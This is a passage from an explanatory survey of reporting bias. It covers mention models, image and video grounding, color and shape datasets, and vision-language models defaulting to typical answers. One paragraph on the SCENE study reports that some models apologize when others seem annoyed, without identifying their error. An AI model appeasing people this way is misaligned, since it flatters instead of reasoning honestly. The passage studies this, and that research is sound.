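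In the largest extraction of this kind, *Social Norms in Cinema*, Rai, Zaveri and colleagues (2025) searched the subtitles of 5,435 Hollywood and Bollywood films for words such as "ashamed" and "proud," discarding stock phrases like "what a shame." They then asked GPT-4 to identify who felt the emotion and why, based on each passage and the lines around it. This produced 10,445 reasons, including eavesdropping on a private conversation and not returning calls after intimacy. In samples of 100 passages from each industry, human checkers found 11% of the Bollywood reasons wrong and 2% of the Hollywood ones.

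That accuracy depended on the characters naming the emotion. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 200 passages without those words, and it detected shame in 25. Both human annotators agreed in only five of those cases, so the researchers dropped implicit shame. This is a serious gap, because people often show disapproval without naming it.

Films also exaggerate, as Rai and colleagues acknowledge, and the number of scenes about a rule reflects what makes good drama, so the list of reasons is more useful than the counts. The list still needs care. For example, one source of shame in the Bollywood films is giving birth to a girl. The extraction may correctly capture what the characters disapprove of, but a developer would hardly want a model to adopt that attitude.

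The size of an apology may be only a partial guide to how serious the broken rule was. Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019) report that in everyday conversation a bare "sorry" tends to go with minor offenses. But when two of them looked for a link between more elaborate apologies and the offenses behind them, the results were inconclusive.

### Reactions in online communities

Online forums record reactions more uniformly. In *The Internet's hidden rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues inferred norms from 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large Reddit communities. Inferring rules from removals is hard because a removed comment comes with no reason attached. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes the method. The researchers selected comments that counted as violations in at least 85 of the 100 communities, used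 software to group them by topic, and read them to work out what was wrong. They identified eight norms that moderators enforce across most of Reddit.

Moderators miss or ignore most violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that they removed one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. They were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove politically inflammatory comments, misogyny and vulgarity. So removals have their own reporting bias, and ranking norms by number of removals would underrate the ones that moderators rarely enforce.

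Votes show approval as well as disapproval. For *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026), three coders compared the highest- and lowest-scored replies to 50 posts in five Reddit health communities and wrote down what might explain the difference. The norm is easier to see when there is a well-received reply to compare against. The coders still had to guess why people voted as they did. They also used the posts with the widest spread of scores, which presumably leaves out norms that every reply follows.

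Current language models could do much of this reading, though they recognize some reactions better than others. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put models into simulated group chats where everyone else followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with dark humor. After the group objected to a breach, Claude Opus 4.7 backed down or apologized 84.3% of the time and Mistral Medium 3.1 57.6%. Across models, the rate was 80.4% after direct criticism and 61.4% after mockery. These figures may overstate understanding, because a model that apologizes whenever anyone seems annoyed would score well without identifying what it did wrong.

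Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also broke the norm less after their first breach if they had already seen more examples of others following it. This result looks more encouraging than NormGym's, where models learned hardly anything from watching others comply. However, an easy norm could produce the same pattern, because the model would go longer before its first breach, see more examples in the meantime, and make fewer mistakes afterward.

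### Expectations that nobody breaks

Except for presupposition and reference to individuals, all of these constructions depend on someone noticing an exception. People write that a tree had no branches because some trees have none, but nobody writes that a man walked to work without moving his legs, or complains that a new colleague failed to grab a cup from across the street. The strongest regularities and norms are therefore the hardest to recover this way. For example, offices presumably have a firm rule against biting visitors, but nobody writes an apology for breaking it.

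Presuppositions reveal some of these unstated expectations, but their coverage is patchy. For example, people who mention their legs presuppose that they have them. *Event knowledge in large language models* cites evidence that reporting bias affects even human learners, since blind people's beliefs about the colors of animals match the inadequate color information in what sighted people say.

When a text mentions an exception, the sentence usually shows what was expected but rarely how strong the expectation was. "Sorry I'm late" implies that people should arrive on time, but estimating how many punctual arrivals go unmentioned for each such apology requires a statistical model of what people omit.

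## Modelling what people leave out

A mention model is a statistical model of which true facts people state and which they leave out. A program can use it to infer the facts behind a text, including those the writer never stated. For example, if writers nearly always mention when someone is late, a story that says only that someone arrived is good evidence that the person was on time.

### Why the usual treatment of missing data fails

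Most standard statistical methods for filling gaps in data assume that the data are missing at random. This means that whether a fact is missing does not depend on the fact itself, once the observed data are taken into account. *Learning Rules from Incomplete Examples via Implicit Mention Models* (Doppa, Sorower and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a doctor who skips a test because other results made it unnecessary. The decision depends only on results in the file, so statisticians can estimate the missing result from patients with similar files who did take the test.

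News reports often break this assumption. Doppa and colleagues quote a story about "an Egyptian-born Canadian" killed in Pakistan. If he had been born in Canada, the reporter would presumably have left out his birthplace, because readers expect Canadians to be born in Canada. So whether a reporter mentions a birthplace depends on what it is. Going by the birthplaces stated in their news stories, only 67.5% of people were born in their country of citizenship. The true figure, taken from Wikipedia, is above 97%.

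The text alone may not reveal the problem. Doppa and colleagues note that no statistical test can in general distinguish data missing at random from data missing because of their own values.

### Counting silence in favor of the rule

One remedy for reporting bias changes only how a program counts examples. To score the rule that people arrive at meetings on time, "conservative" scoring uses only arrivals where the text shows whether the person was on time, and calculates the share who were. "Aggressive" scoring counts every arrival as punctual unless the text contradicts it.

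Suppose 1,000 people in a set of stories arrive at meetings, 900 of them on time. The writers mention lateness for 80% of the people who are late and punctuality for 2% of those who are on time. The text then describes 80 people as late and 18 as punctual, and doesn't specify either for the other 902. Conservative scoring, which ignores the unspecified cases, estimates punctuality at 18 out of 98, or 18%. Aggressive scoring, which counts them as punctual, estimates it at 920 out of 1,000, or 92%, which is close to the true 90%.

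Aggressive scoring can only overestimate how often people follow a rule, because it counts every unmentioned breach as compliance. If the writers mentioned only 30% of late arrivals, it would put compliance at 97%. If they never mentioned lateness, it would put compliance at 100%, however often people were late. Doppa and colleagues proved that it still ranks rules in the right order, but their proof assumes that writers are equally likely to mention a breach of any rule. That is implausible for norms, since people write about murders much more readily than about late arrivals.

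The method did well on a small set of news stories about ships hijacked by Somali pirates. The program had to infer missing events, such as that a captured ship had first been attacked. After training on 25 ships, it was tested on ten others and got 96% of the missing events right with aggressive scoring and 72% with conservative scoring. A standard method that ignores the bias got 58%.

But aggressive scoring needs a reasonable number of stated facts. Doppa and colleagues also tested it on medical records from which they had deleted predictable facts. With 60% of those facts missing from the training data, aggressive scoring was about 85% accurate and beat the standard method. With 80% missing, it was only about 20% accurate and did worse than the standard method. Everyday compliance is probably missing from text at a much higher rate than 80%.

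### Reconstructing a football game

Most of the same researchers also built an explicit mention model, described in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011). The model starts from simple statements that another program has extracted from news stories, such as which team lost a football game, and then combines four main kinds of rule.

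| Kind of rule | Football example | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-to-fact | If one team lost, the other won | This is the knowledge the program should learn |
| Fact-to-mention | If a team won, the report mentions it | Writers tend to state facts |
| Mention-to-fact | If the report mentions that a team won, it won | Writers tell the truth |
| Mention-to-mention | If the report mentions the loser, it does not mention the winner | Writers leave out what readers can infer |

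Another kind of rule deals with exceptions. If a stated fact would lead readers to a false conclusion, the writer adds the fact that corrects it. For example, a reporter who calls someone Egyptian-born also mentions that he is Canadian.

Some of these rules conflict. A report that names only the loser obeys the mention-to-mention rule but breaks the fact-to-mention rule. The program handles such conflicts with Markov Logic, a framework that gives each rule a weight, which works as a penalty for breaking it. The probability of any combination of facts and mentions is proportional to

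exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies)

Suppose the only extracted statements are that San Francisco played Chicago and that Chicago lost. Let the fact-to-fact rule have a weight of 2 and the fact-to-mention rule a weight of 0.5 (both numbers are invented). If San Francisco won, the first rule is satisfied but the second is broken, because the report doesn't mention the win. If San Francisco didn't win, the reverse is true. The odds that San Francisco won are therefore exp(2 − 0.5), or about 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%.

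The mention-to-mention rule holds either way, so it doesn't affect this calculation. It matters when the program learns the weights, because it explains why reports that name the loser so often omit the winner. Without it, the program might treat those omissions as evidence that a losing team's opponent often doesn't win.

To learn, the program first proposes fact-to-fact rules. It tries every combination of relations up to a set length and keeps the ones that the mentions support best. It then generates the mention rules automatically from templates. Finding the weights is harder, because the program sees only mentions and never the facts themselves. It uses a procedure called expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps:

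1. Use the current weights to estimate how likely each hidden fact is, such as San Francisco's win.
2. Treat these estimates as if they were data, and adjust the weights to fit them.

The program repeats both steps until the weights settle, which took two or three rounds on the news stories. Useless rules end up with weights near zero.

Sorower and colleagues compared this with a version that assumes facts are missing at random.

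| Task | Mention model | Missing at random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reconstructable football games completed | 100% | 50% |
| Probability given to a missing birthplace | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Probability given to a missing citizenship | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Probability given to a hijacked ship's missing country of ownership | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Probability given to a hijacked ship's missing flag | 1.000 | 0.519 |

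A game is reconstructable if a program with the correct rules could complete it. The datasets were tiny. The program learned from 56 games and was tested on 55. Only six mentions of people in the citizenship data included both a birthplace and a citizenship, and there were 41 hijacking stories.

Football is also an unusually easy case because the winner determines the loser, so readers can infer the loser from a report that names only the winner. Doppa and colleagues found that conservative and aggressive scoring did equally well on football, as one would expect if the facts were missing at random. Sorower and colleagues attribute the weaker method's poor score to the difficulty of the test reports, none of which stated all the facts in any rule.

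Birthplaces and ships are better tests because those rules have exceptions, but the mention model looks overconfident on them. A probability of 1.000 doesn't allow for a reporter who didn't know that a Canadian was born in Egypt, or didn't bother to mention it. Ships often fly a foreign flag, and the two countries differed in 14 of the 16 stories that gave both. The model over-corrects by treating a match as certain whenever a story gives only one country.

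Sorower and colleagues generated artificial reports from real game records to see how sparse the text could get. In the sparsest set, no training report was complete, yet the program restored every fact in 41% of equally sparse test games. It also learned the reasonable but false rule that the home team always wins.

The program's running time is another obstacle, because it grows exponentially with the number of related kinds of fact. A hijacking involves more than ten kinds, including attack, capture, ransom and release, and an ordinary day at an office involves far more. Sorower and colleagues say that handling hijackings would require better methods of inference.

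### Separating presence from mention in images

A neural network can learn a mention model with much less computation per fact. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) used photo captions, which leave a lot out, to train networks to recognize what is in a photo. In one of their examples, a caption calls a scooter yellow, while the caption for a bunch of bananas doesn't give a color.

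An ordinary network trained on these captions learns that the bananas are not yellow, or at least that "yellow" is the wrong answer for them. Misra and colleagues' network instead makes two estimates for each word. One is visual presence, the probability that the thing is in the photo. The other is relevance, the probability that someone would mention it. The network combines them as

P(mentioned) = P(mentioned if present) × P(present) + P(mentioned if absent) × P(absent)

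In training, the network compares only this combined probability with the captions. Suppose yellow is present in a photo of bananas with probability 0.9, people mention it 5% of the time when it is present, and they never mention it when it is absent. The probability of a mention is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. If the caption doesn't mention yellow, the probability that it is present becomes

(0.9 × 0.95) / (1 − 0.045) ≈ 0.895

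So the missing word hardly changes the estimate. But if people mentioned yellow 80% of the time, as they might for scooters, its absence from the caption would lower the probability to 0.64.

The researchers trained the networks on about 80,000 photos from COCO, a dataset with five captions per photo, and used the 1,000 most common caption words. They scored the networks by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a network ranks the photos that match a word above those that don't. The table gives the main results. The last row shows results from training on about 75,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with their owners' tags in place of captions.

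| Test | Ordinary network | Predicting presence | Predicting mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, matching people's captions | 34.0 | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| COCO, matching full labels for 73 kinds of object | 63.7 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| Flickr, matching people's tags | 5.7 | 9.8 | 11.2 |

The Flickr score nearly doubled, but it was measured against the same kind of tags the network was trained on. The improvement shows that the network got better at predicting what people tag, though it may not have got better at detecting what is in the photos. The full labels are a much better reference, because annotators marked these objects in the photos whether or not anyone had mentioned them. A network trained on full labels scored 76.3, so the mention model closed about a quarter of the gap without using any full labels.

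Even on that test, predicting presence beat predicting mention by only 0.3 points. Misra and colleagues explain that people tend to mention these objects anyway when they are large. The test also includes only objects like bicycles and leaves out typical properties, such as the yellow of a banana, where the bias should be strongest.

Much of the benefit came from letting relevance vary from photo to photo. With a fixed mention rate for each word, the score on captions rose only from 34.0 to 34.3. People mention a fence that separates them from a bear but ignore one around a soccer field. A mention model for text would also need a rate for "late" that varies with context, since people comment more on a late groom than on a late colleague.

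### Speakers who never repeat themselves

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked what a model could learn from text alone if all speakers followed Grice's maxims perfectly. Their idealized speakers choose each sentence by weighing its information against its cost, such as its length:

P(sentence) ∝ exp(α × new information − cost)

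Here α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. These speakers seldom say what the listener can already infer, because it gives no new information. After "I have two cats," they are unlikely to add "I have a cat."

The first of those sentences entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. Merrill and colleagues proved that, for such speakers, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

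P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

The right-hand side measures how likely a speaker is to repeat y rather than stop, and repetition is completely redundant. If y is just as redundant after x, x must already imply it. So, in principle, a model that gave the exact probability of every text could be used to work out what speakers leave unsaid because it is already implied.

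Those probabilities are hard to obtain. The researchers estimate that testing pairs of four-word sentences by counting would require about 10 billion sentences, and that ten-word sentences would require 10 million times as many. They checked the theory only on simulated speakers with a vocabulary of seven utterances.

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to ordinary sentences, using probabilities from language models such as Llama 2. The test detected entailment better than chance on standard datasets, but entailed sentences were more likely to come next, whereas the theory predicts that they are less likely.

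The researchers explain the reversal by suggesting that people are more redundant than the theory allows. In one restaurant review, the writer complained of finding a lemon in a beer, then stressed that it was a lemon and not an orange. People also sum up and draw conclusions. In samples from six collections of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Perfectly Gricean speakers would produce such sentences less than 0.01% of the time. Errors in the language models' probabilities could also have contributed to the reversal.

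Entailment differs from common knowledge, so a reviewer who repeats a complaint may still never mention that bananas are yellow. But the reversal is a good reason to measure how people omit things before relying on a theory of omission. The rule that writers leave out what readers can infer may hold for football reports but not for reviews.

### Rare or seldom mentioned?

All of these methods face an identification problem. As with the counts of "was late," text reveals only the product of real-world frequency and mention rate. Suppose 4.5% of banana captions contain the word "yellow," and people never use it for bananas of another color. At least three explanations fit equally well:

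| Bananas that are yellow | Yellow bananas that captions call yellow | Captions with "yellow" | Yellow bananas among the other captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 89.5% |
| 9% | 50% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 4.5% | 100% | 4.5% | 0% |

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when only some positive cases are labeled and everything else is unlabeled. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that missing labels may mean that positive cases are rare or that annotators seldom label them. Telling these explanations apart requires a further assumption. The strongest one the survey lists is that positive and negative cases never look alike, so anything resembling a labeled case must be positive. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), the proposed assumptions all attribute as many missing labels as possible to infrequent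 labeling rather than rarity. For punctuality, this would mean assuming that as many as possible of the arrivals whose timing goes unmentioned were on time, which risks over-correction.

Sorower and colleagues could rely on every football game having two teams and one winner. Misra and colleagues had photos, but their formula alone doesn't prevent the network from treating yellow as rare and always mentioned. For the first two of four passes through the data, they train the network as though people mention everything present and nothing else. They let relevance vary only in the last two. This seems to work, but it doesn't guarantee that the final split between presence and relevance is right.

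Repeated reports of the same event can also separate the two quantities. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees in New York. A neighborhood with few reports may have few fallen trees or residents who seldom call. The researchers proved that reports can't distinguish these if one discards the duplicates. With duplicates, the first report shows that the tree has fallen, and later ones show how often people report it:

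reporting rate = number of later reports / total time the incidents stayed open after the first report

Suppose 100 fallen trees each lie in the street for ten days after the first report and attract 50 more reports in total. That is 50 reports in 1,000 tree-days, so the average delay before a tree is first reported is 20 days. This assumes that people report at the same steady rate before and after someone else has called. Liu and colleagues found that residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens, even after accounting for the type of incident.

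The overlap between sources can similarly be used to estimate how many events there were in total. If newspapers report 60 shipwrecks, the coast guard reports 50, and 30 appear in both, then newspapers reported 60% of the coast guard's cases. If they also reported 60% of all shipwrecks, there were 100. But if reporters learn about wrecks from the coast guard, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

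Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, use a more complex version that allows for such links. From four types of source covering 1,562 deadly incidents between 2014 and 2025, they estimate that 2,200 to 2,591 occurred. They also measure reporting bias toward dramatic events without a complete count. Incidents with more deaths were more likely to appear in the records, so the missing ones are mostly small.

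These methods need some reports of each type of event. Two colleagues may both complain about the same late arrival, but usually neither writes about a punctual arrival.

The most direct solution is to compare what people write with a reference measurement, such as official statistics. Weather is a convenient case because daily records exist. *OMG, I Have to Tweet that!* (Kıcıman, 2012) compared a year of tweets about weather with the actual weather. A single model explained over 40% of the variation in tweet rates, using basic weather data and how extreme, expected and sudden each event was. Separate models for each metropolitan area explained 70% on average. Mention rates are therefore partly predictable, but a model fitted in one place may not work as well in another.

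### What a mention model for norms would need

The models by Doppa, Sorower, Misra and their colleagues all concern facts. To estimate how often people follow a norm, a mention model would first need to find the occasions when the norm applies, including those where the writer doesn't mention it. For punctuality, a program would have to notice that someone in a story arrives at a meeting even if nobody comments on the time. Current language models could probably do that.

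The model would also need mention rates for both following and breaking the norm. These presumably differ between genres, and between stories about oneself and stories about others. The effect of silence depends on the two rates:

odds of compliance after silence = odds before × (1 − mention rate for compliance) / (1 − mention rate for breaches)

Here each mention rate is the chance that a writer mentions a single case. In the earlier example, writers mention 2% of punctual arrivals and 80% of late ones, and the odds of punctuality are 9 to 1. If a writer doesn't mention an arrival, the odds that it was punctual rise to about 44 to 1, a probability of 98%. But people hide some breaches. Suppose writers mention 1% of padded expense claims and 0.1% of honest ones. When a claim goes unmentioned, the odds that it was honest are multiplied by only 1.009, so the estimate depends almost entirely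 on the odds the model assumed at the start.

Social approval is difficult to infer for a different reason. Writers seldom add that stealing is wrong, but they also don't comment on acts that nobody minds, so a missing judgment could mean strong disapproval or none. The program would have to rely on other clues, such as whether people apologize for the act.

*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2008) comes closer to the case of social norms. It estimates how satisfied traders really are on sites where buyer and seller can rate each other, treating a trader's decision not to leave a rating as evidence. Reporting on these sites is biased toward good conduct. According to a summary from the R. H. Smith School of Business (2008), the rate of positive reviews on eBay is unrealistically high, and patients could similarly hold back bad reviews of doctors for fear of a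 lawsuit. So a mention model for norms cannot simply assume that people over-report breaches.

Trading sites are also a favorable setting because they record every sale, including those that nobody rated. Most everyday norms have no such record. For example, nobody lists every occasion on which one person could have greeted another, though a camera might capture some of them.

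## Learning the ordinary from images and video

A photo of a fruit bowl shows that the bananas are yellow, even if nobody would bother to say so. Researchers use the term grounding for learning from images, video or other records of the world, with or without text. Grounding can reduce reporting bias because a camera records whatever is in front of it, including things the photographer would never mention.

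Suppose 1,000 kitchen photos include bananas, yellow in 900 of them and green in 100. Suppose also that captions mention the color of 5% of the yellow bananas and half of the green ones. The captions would then describe 45 bananas as yellow and 50 as green. The yellow share would be 47% if we counted captions and 90% if we counted photos.

This works because nobody took the photos to show the color of the bananas. It works less well for the things people meant to photograph. People photograph weddings far more often than commutes, so photo collections overstate how common weddings are, much as text does. In the earlier formula, a recording rate replaces the mention rate, and recording rates are close to equal only for things that were in the frame by accident. So photos should help more with colors, shapes and furniture than with how often people do things.

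### Passing visual knowledge to a language model

The most common method is joint training on images and text. CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI, has one network for images and another for text, and learns to match captions to photos. For most later systems, developers attach a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, to a trained language model. They then train the combination, called a vision-language model, to answer questions about images.

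Distillation transfers knowledge from a model trained on images (the teacher) to one that processes only text (the student). Both receive the same sentence with a word missing, but the teacher also receives the accompanying picture. Training then adjusts the student until its probabilities for the missing word match the teacher's. If the teacher gives "yellow" a high probability for bananas, the student learns to do the same.

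A system can also produce a picture for each question. Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, feed the question to an image generator, or retrieve an existing image to save time. A vision encoder processes the picture, and the system combines the result with the text to choose an answer. To teach the system to use both, they trained it on about 849,000 question-and-answer pairs with images. In one of their examples, the question is how to butter toast, and a model trained only on text may miss that butter is usually too solid to dip things into.

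Park and colleagues report that their system, with under a billion parameters, beat much larger models, including GPT-4, on common-sense benchmarks. This is weak evidence about reporting bias because the benchmarks test many kinds of common sense at once, and the paper describes the bias almost backwards, as a tendency of text to emphasize common situations and overlook rarer ones. An image generator also learns from pictures and captions that people chose to publish, so it probably inherits some of the distortions in them.

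### The colors of 521 objects

CoDa, the color dataset that large language models later did well on, began as a test of whether images help models learn the colors of objects. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) first tried to get colors from photos but gave up because lighting varies, software often fails to separate an object cleanly from its background, and pixel values don't correspond neatly to color words.

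Researchers paid online workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how often an object appears in each of 11 colors. The workers saw only the object's name. Each batch of 25 objects included spinach, and the researchers rejected the batch if green received less than half of the worker's total rating for spinach. They converted each worker's ratings for an object into shares for each color, then averaged the shares across workers.

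This procedure tends to make the shares more even. If a worker rates lemons 5 for yellow and 1 for green, the shares become 83% yellow and 17% green, though the worker probably meant that green lemons are rare. The average for lemons was 73% yellow. CoDa is therefore more reliable about which color is typical than about exact frequencies.

The researchers used clustering software to sort the objects into three groups by how concentrated their colors were. They also counted how often a color word comes right before each object's name in Google's corpus of books.

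| Group | Objects | Examples | Average share of mentions with a color |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical color | 198 | Carrot, spinach | 5.6% |
| A few typical colors | 208 | Apple, street light | 9.7% |
| Any color | 115 | Shirt, car | 20.3% |

As one would expect from Grice's maxim, writers mention color least when readers can already guess it.

CLIP cannot fill in a missing word, so the researchers could not prompt it for colors. They froze each model, trained a small network to predict an object's color shares from the model's internal numbers, and tested the network on objects left out of its training.

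| Model | Trained on images? | Correlation with people's judgments | Distance from people's judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.54 | 0.137 |
| RoBERTa | No | 0.55 | 0.123 |
| CLIP | Yes | 0.64 | 0.065 |

Here the correlation is the average of two rank correlations, and the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. CLIP's distance was about half that of the text-only models when the small network was trained on 311 objects. With only 13 objects, it was 0.168, barely below GPT-2's 0.178. CLIP's training text also differed from that of the other models because it consisted of captions, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the captions.

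### Shape, material, size and company

*Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to shape, material, size and which things appear together. Its dataset, ViComTe, draws mainly on Visual Genome, a collection of photos in which annotators described the objects in detail. For size, the researchers sorted nouns into five classes, from tiny to huge.

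Descriptions of photos were a fairly good substitute for asking people about colors. For objects with one typical color, the most common color in Visual Genome's photo descriptions matched the most common answer people gave in CoDa 80% of the time, compared with 36% for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's top color for penguins was blue because there is a species called the blue penguin. Visual Genome also had some misleading results, such as mostly black mice, because the mice in its photos were computer mice.

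The researchers compared BERT with Oscar, a similar model trained on captioned images, and with a version of BERT distilled from Oscar. They tested each model with ordinary prompts and again after prompt tuning, which uses solved examples to find the prompt that works best. The table shows how often each model's top answer matched Visual Genome's, before and after tuning.

| Property | BERT | BERT distilled from Oscar | Oscar |
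|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 12% → 47% | 28% → 65% | 24% → 68% |
| Shape | 7% → 76% | 37% → 83% | 53% → 81% |
| Material | 30% → 45% | 38% → 66% | 43% → 66% |

BERT's low scores on shape were mostly due to bad prompts, since tuning the prompts cut Oscar's lead from 46 points to 5. Oscar's lead grew on color and material, however. Distillation preserved nearly all of the benefit of images, which is encouraging for text-only models meant to predict what things look like. Images made almost no difference to judgments of size, and all the models were poor at predicting which things appear together.

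To find out how much of Oscar's advantage over ordinary BERT came from the captions, the researchers trained another BERT from scratch on the caption text alone. It matched people's color judgments better than ordinary BERT did, so part of the advantage came from training on text about visible things. Oscar did better still, so the images helped too.

Image training reduced reporting bias but did not remove it. Every model's color predictions, including those of the image-trained models, correlated more strongly with Wikipedia's color counts than with CoDa. The gap was largest for BERT.

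Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models did no better, and concluded that the data mattered most. But their models were far smaller than PaLM and GPT-3, which later learned most typical colors from text alone.

### What newer models learn from images

No one seems to have published a rerun of CoDa or ViComTe on the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, so the recent evidence is less direct. Some of it is about whether vision encoders learn what is typical, and the rest is about whether that knowledge affects answers to questions that come without a picture.

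Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, removed the color from photos of 708 kinds of object. They then trained a simple classifier to predict each object's typical color from a vision encoder's output, and tested it on kinds of object left out of its training. The classifier can predict yellow for a gray banana only if the encoder represents bananas somewhat like lemons and daffodils.

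It was right 40% to 44% of the time, depending on the encoder, while always guessing the most common color would have scored 14%. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, did best. So an encoder can learn typical colors without anyone describing them.

Models do not always use that knowledge when they answer questions. Chen and colleagues also showed the gray photos to three small vision-language models and asked for each object's typical color. Molmo was right 44.5% of the time, mPLUG-Owl 25.6% and PaliGemma 4.1%, although a classifier could identify the color from the internal representations of all three about equally well. Larger models may do better.

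The second matter is more important for correcting a chatbot, since most questions about what people usually do will come without a picture. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, compared vision-language models with the text-only models they were built from. The task was to count rectangles and trapezoids, either in a drawing or from a list of its lines' coordinates. The vision-language models did well with the drawing, but with the list they did no better than the text-only models.

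The researchers then tried self-distillation. They gave a copy of the model only the coordinates and trained it to match the internal numbers the original produces when it is also given the drawing. The copy got better at counting shapes from text, even though this training included no counting questions. So visual training can improve text-only answers, but the usual training method may not be enough. Geometry is very different from everyday expectations, though, so self-distillation may not bring the same gain for punctuality.

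Other results are mixed. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), training a model on images improved its later performance on an artificial text-only task about colors and shapes. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models often beat their text-only counterparts on written questions about categories. Both kinds of model had learned much the same facts about categories, but the vision-language models used them better.

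The amount of text may also matter. *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) found that images can help a model learn some aspects of word meaning, but that patterns in the language can override what it learns from the images. This makes reporting bias harder to correct, because large models are usually trained on an enormous amount of text before they are trained on any images.

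*How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) found that language models represent the non-sensory features of concepts about as people do but lag well behind on sensory and motor features. An earlier comparison, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), linked GPT-4's more human-like ratings of sensory and motor features to its visual training. But GPT-4 differed from its predecessors in many other ways, so visual training may not be the cause.

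### Counting two legs on a three-legged bird

Reporting bias makes a model overestimate how common unusual things are. Vision-language models also make the opposite error by giving the usual answer when the picture contradicts it.

For *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. The models were right every time about the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures and some related puzzles, they averaged 17% accuracy, and only 2% on animals. About three-quarters of their answers were the ones the researchers had predicted from prior knowledge or, in some puzzles, from the surrounding pattern.

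A simple classifier could count the legs from the vision encoders' output with 95% accuracy, so the encoders did not cause the errors. Erasing the background raised the models' average score from 17% to 38%, which suggests that a familiar scene prompts the usual answer. Writing the subject's name on the picture made the models do slightly worse.

Newer models still do this. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one altered one.

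| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

When the models answered wrongly on altered pictures, they gave the normal count 77% of the time. They did worst when a part had been removed, giving the normal count for about two-thirds of those pictures, compared with about a third or fewer of the pictures with a part added. Warning the models that some images were altered raised their average score by only 4.3 points. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, but switching it on for four models added only 3.8 points.

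Birds ordinarily do have two legs, so these scores overstate how often the habit causes mistakes in ordinary life. The habit matters more when the task is to spot something abnormal. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the answer that fits normal expectations on 66% of altered medical images.

These results also bear on how strongly to correct for reporting bias. People rarely write that birds have two legs, yet the models expect it so strongly that they overlook a third leg. Training them on more ordinary birds would not fix this and might make it worse. With norms, a model that has learned that people usually greet each other might similarly report a greeting that never took place. A good correction gives the model accurate expectations to use when it has no other evidence, without making it ignore evidence that contradicts them.

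Part of the cause may be the way developers train these models. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measured how much training raises the probability of the correct answer when the model does not get the picture:

language bias = ln [P(answer | question) after training / P(answer | question) before training]

They compared this with the same quantity when the model gets the picture. If training taught the model to use the picture, the probability should rise much more with the picture than without it. In LLaVA, an older open model, it rose almost as much without the picture as with it. The model could improve at questions about the color of bananas by learning to answer "yellow" whatever the picture showed.

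Adding a penalty for this bias to the training objective brought small gains on most general benchmarks. A stronger penalty applied later, when the model learns from people's preferences between answers, reduced one measure of invented detail by 27%. Training on unusual examples seems to help in a narrower range of cases. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), two small models trained to count legs on simple computer-drawn animals improved from 0% to between 22% and 35% on altered animals, but much less on other altered objects.

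### Filming everyday life

Video is a more natural source for learning norms than photos, because norms are about what people do and photos show what things look like. But ordinary video collections have a strong selection bias, since people seldom upload footage of themselves folding laundry. Researchers have tried to avoid this by having people act out their routines or wear a camera.

Charades, a dataset from 2016, uses staged videos to capture the dull household scenes that rarely appear on YouTube or television. Online workers wrote short scripts using objects and actions from supplied lists, and others acted them out at home on camera. The dataset has nearly 10,000 clips, each about 30 seconds long, of people doing things like opening a fridge or tidying a shelf. A model can learn from the clips what these actions look like, but not how often people do them in real life, because the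 frequencies come from the lists and scripts.

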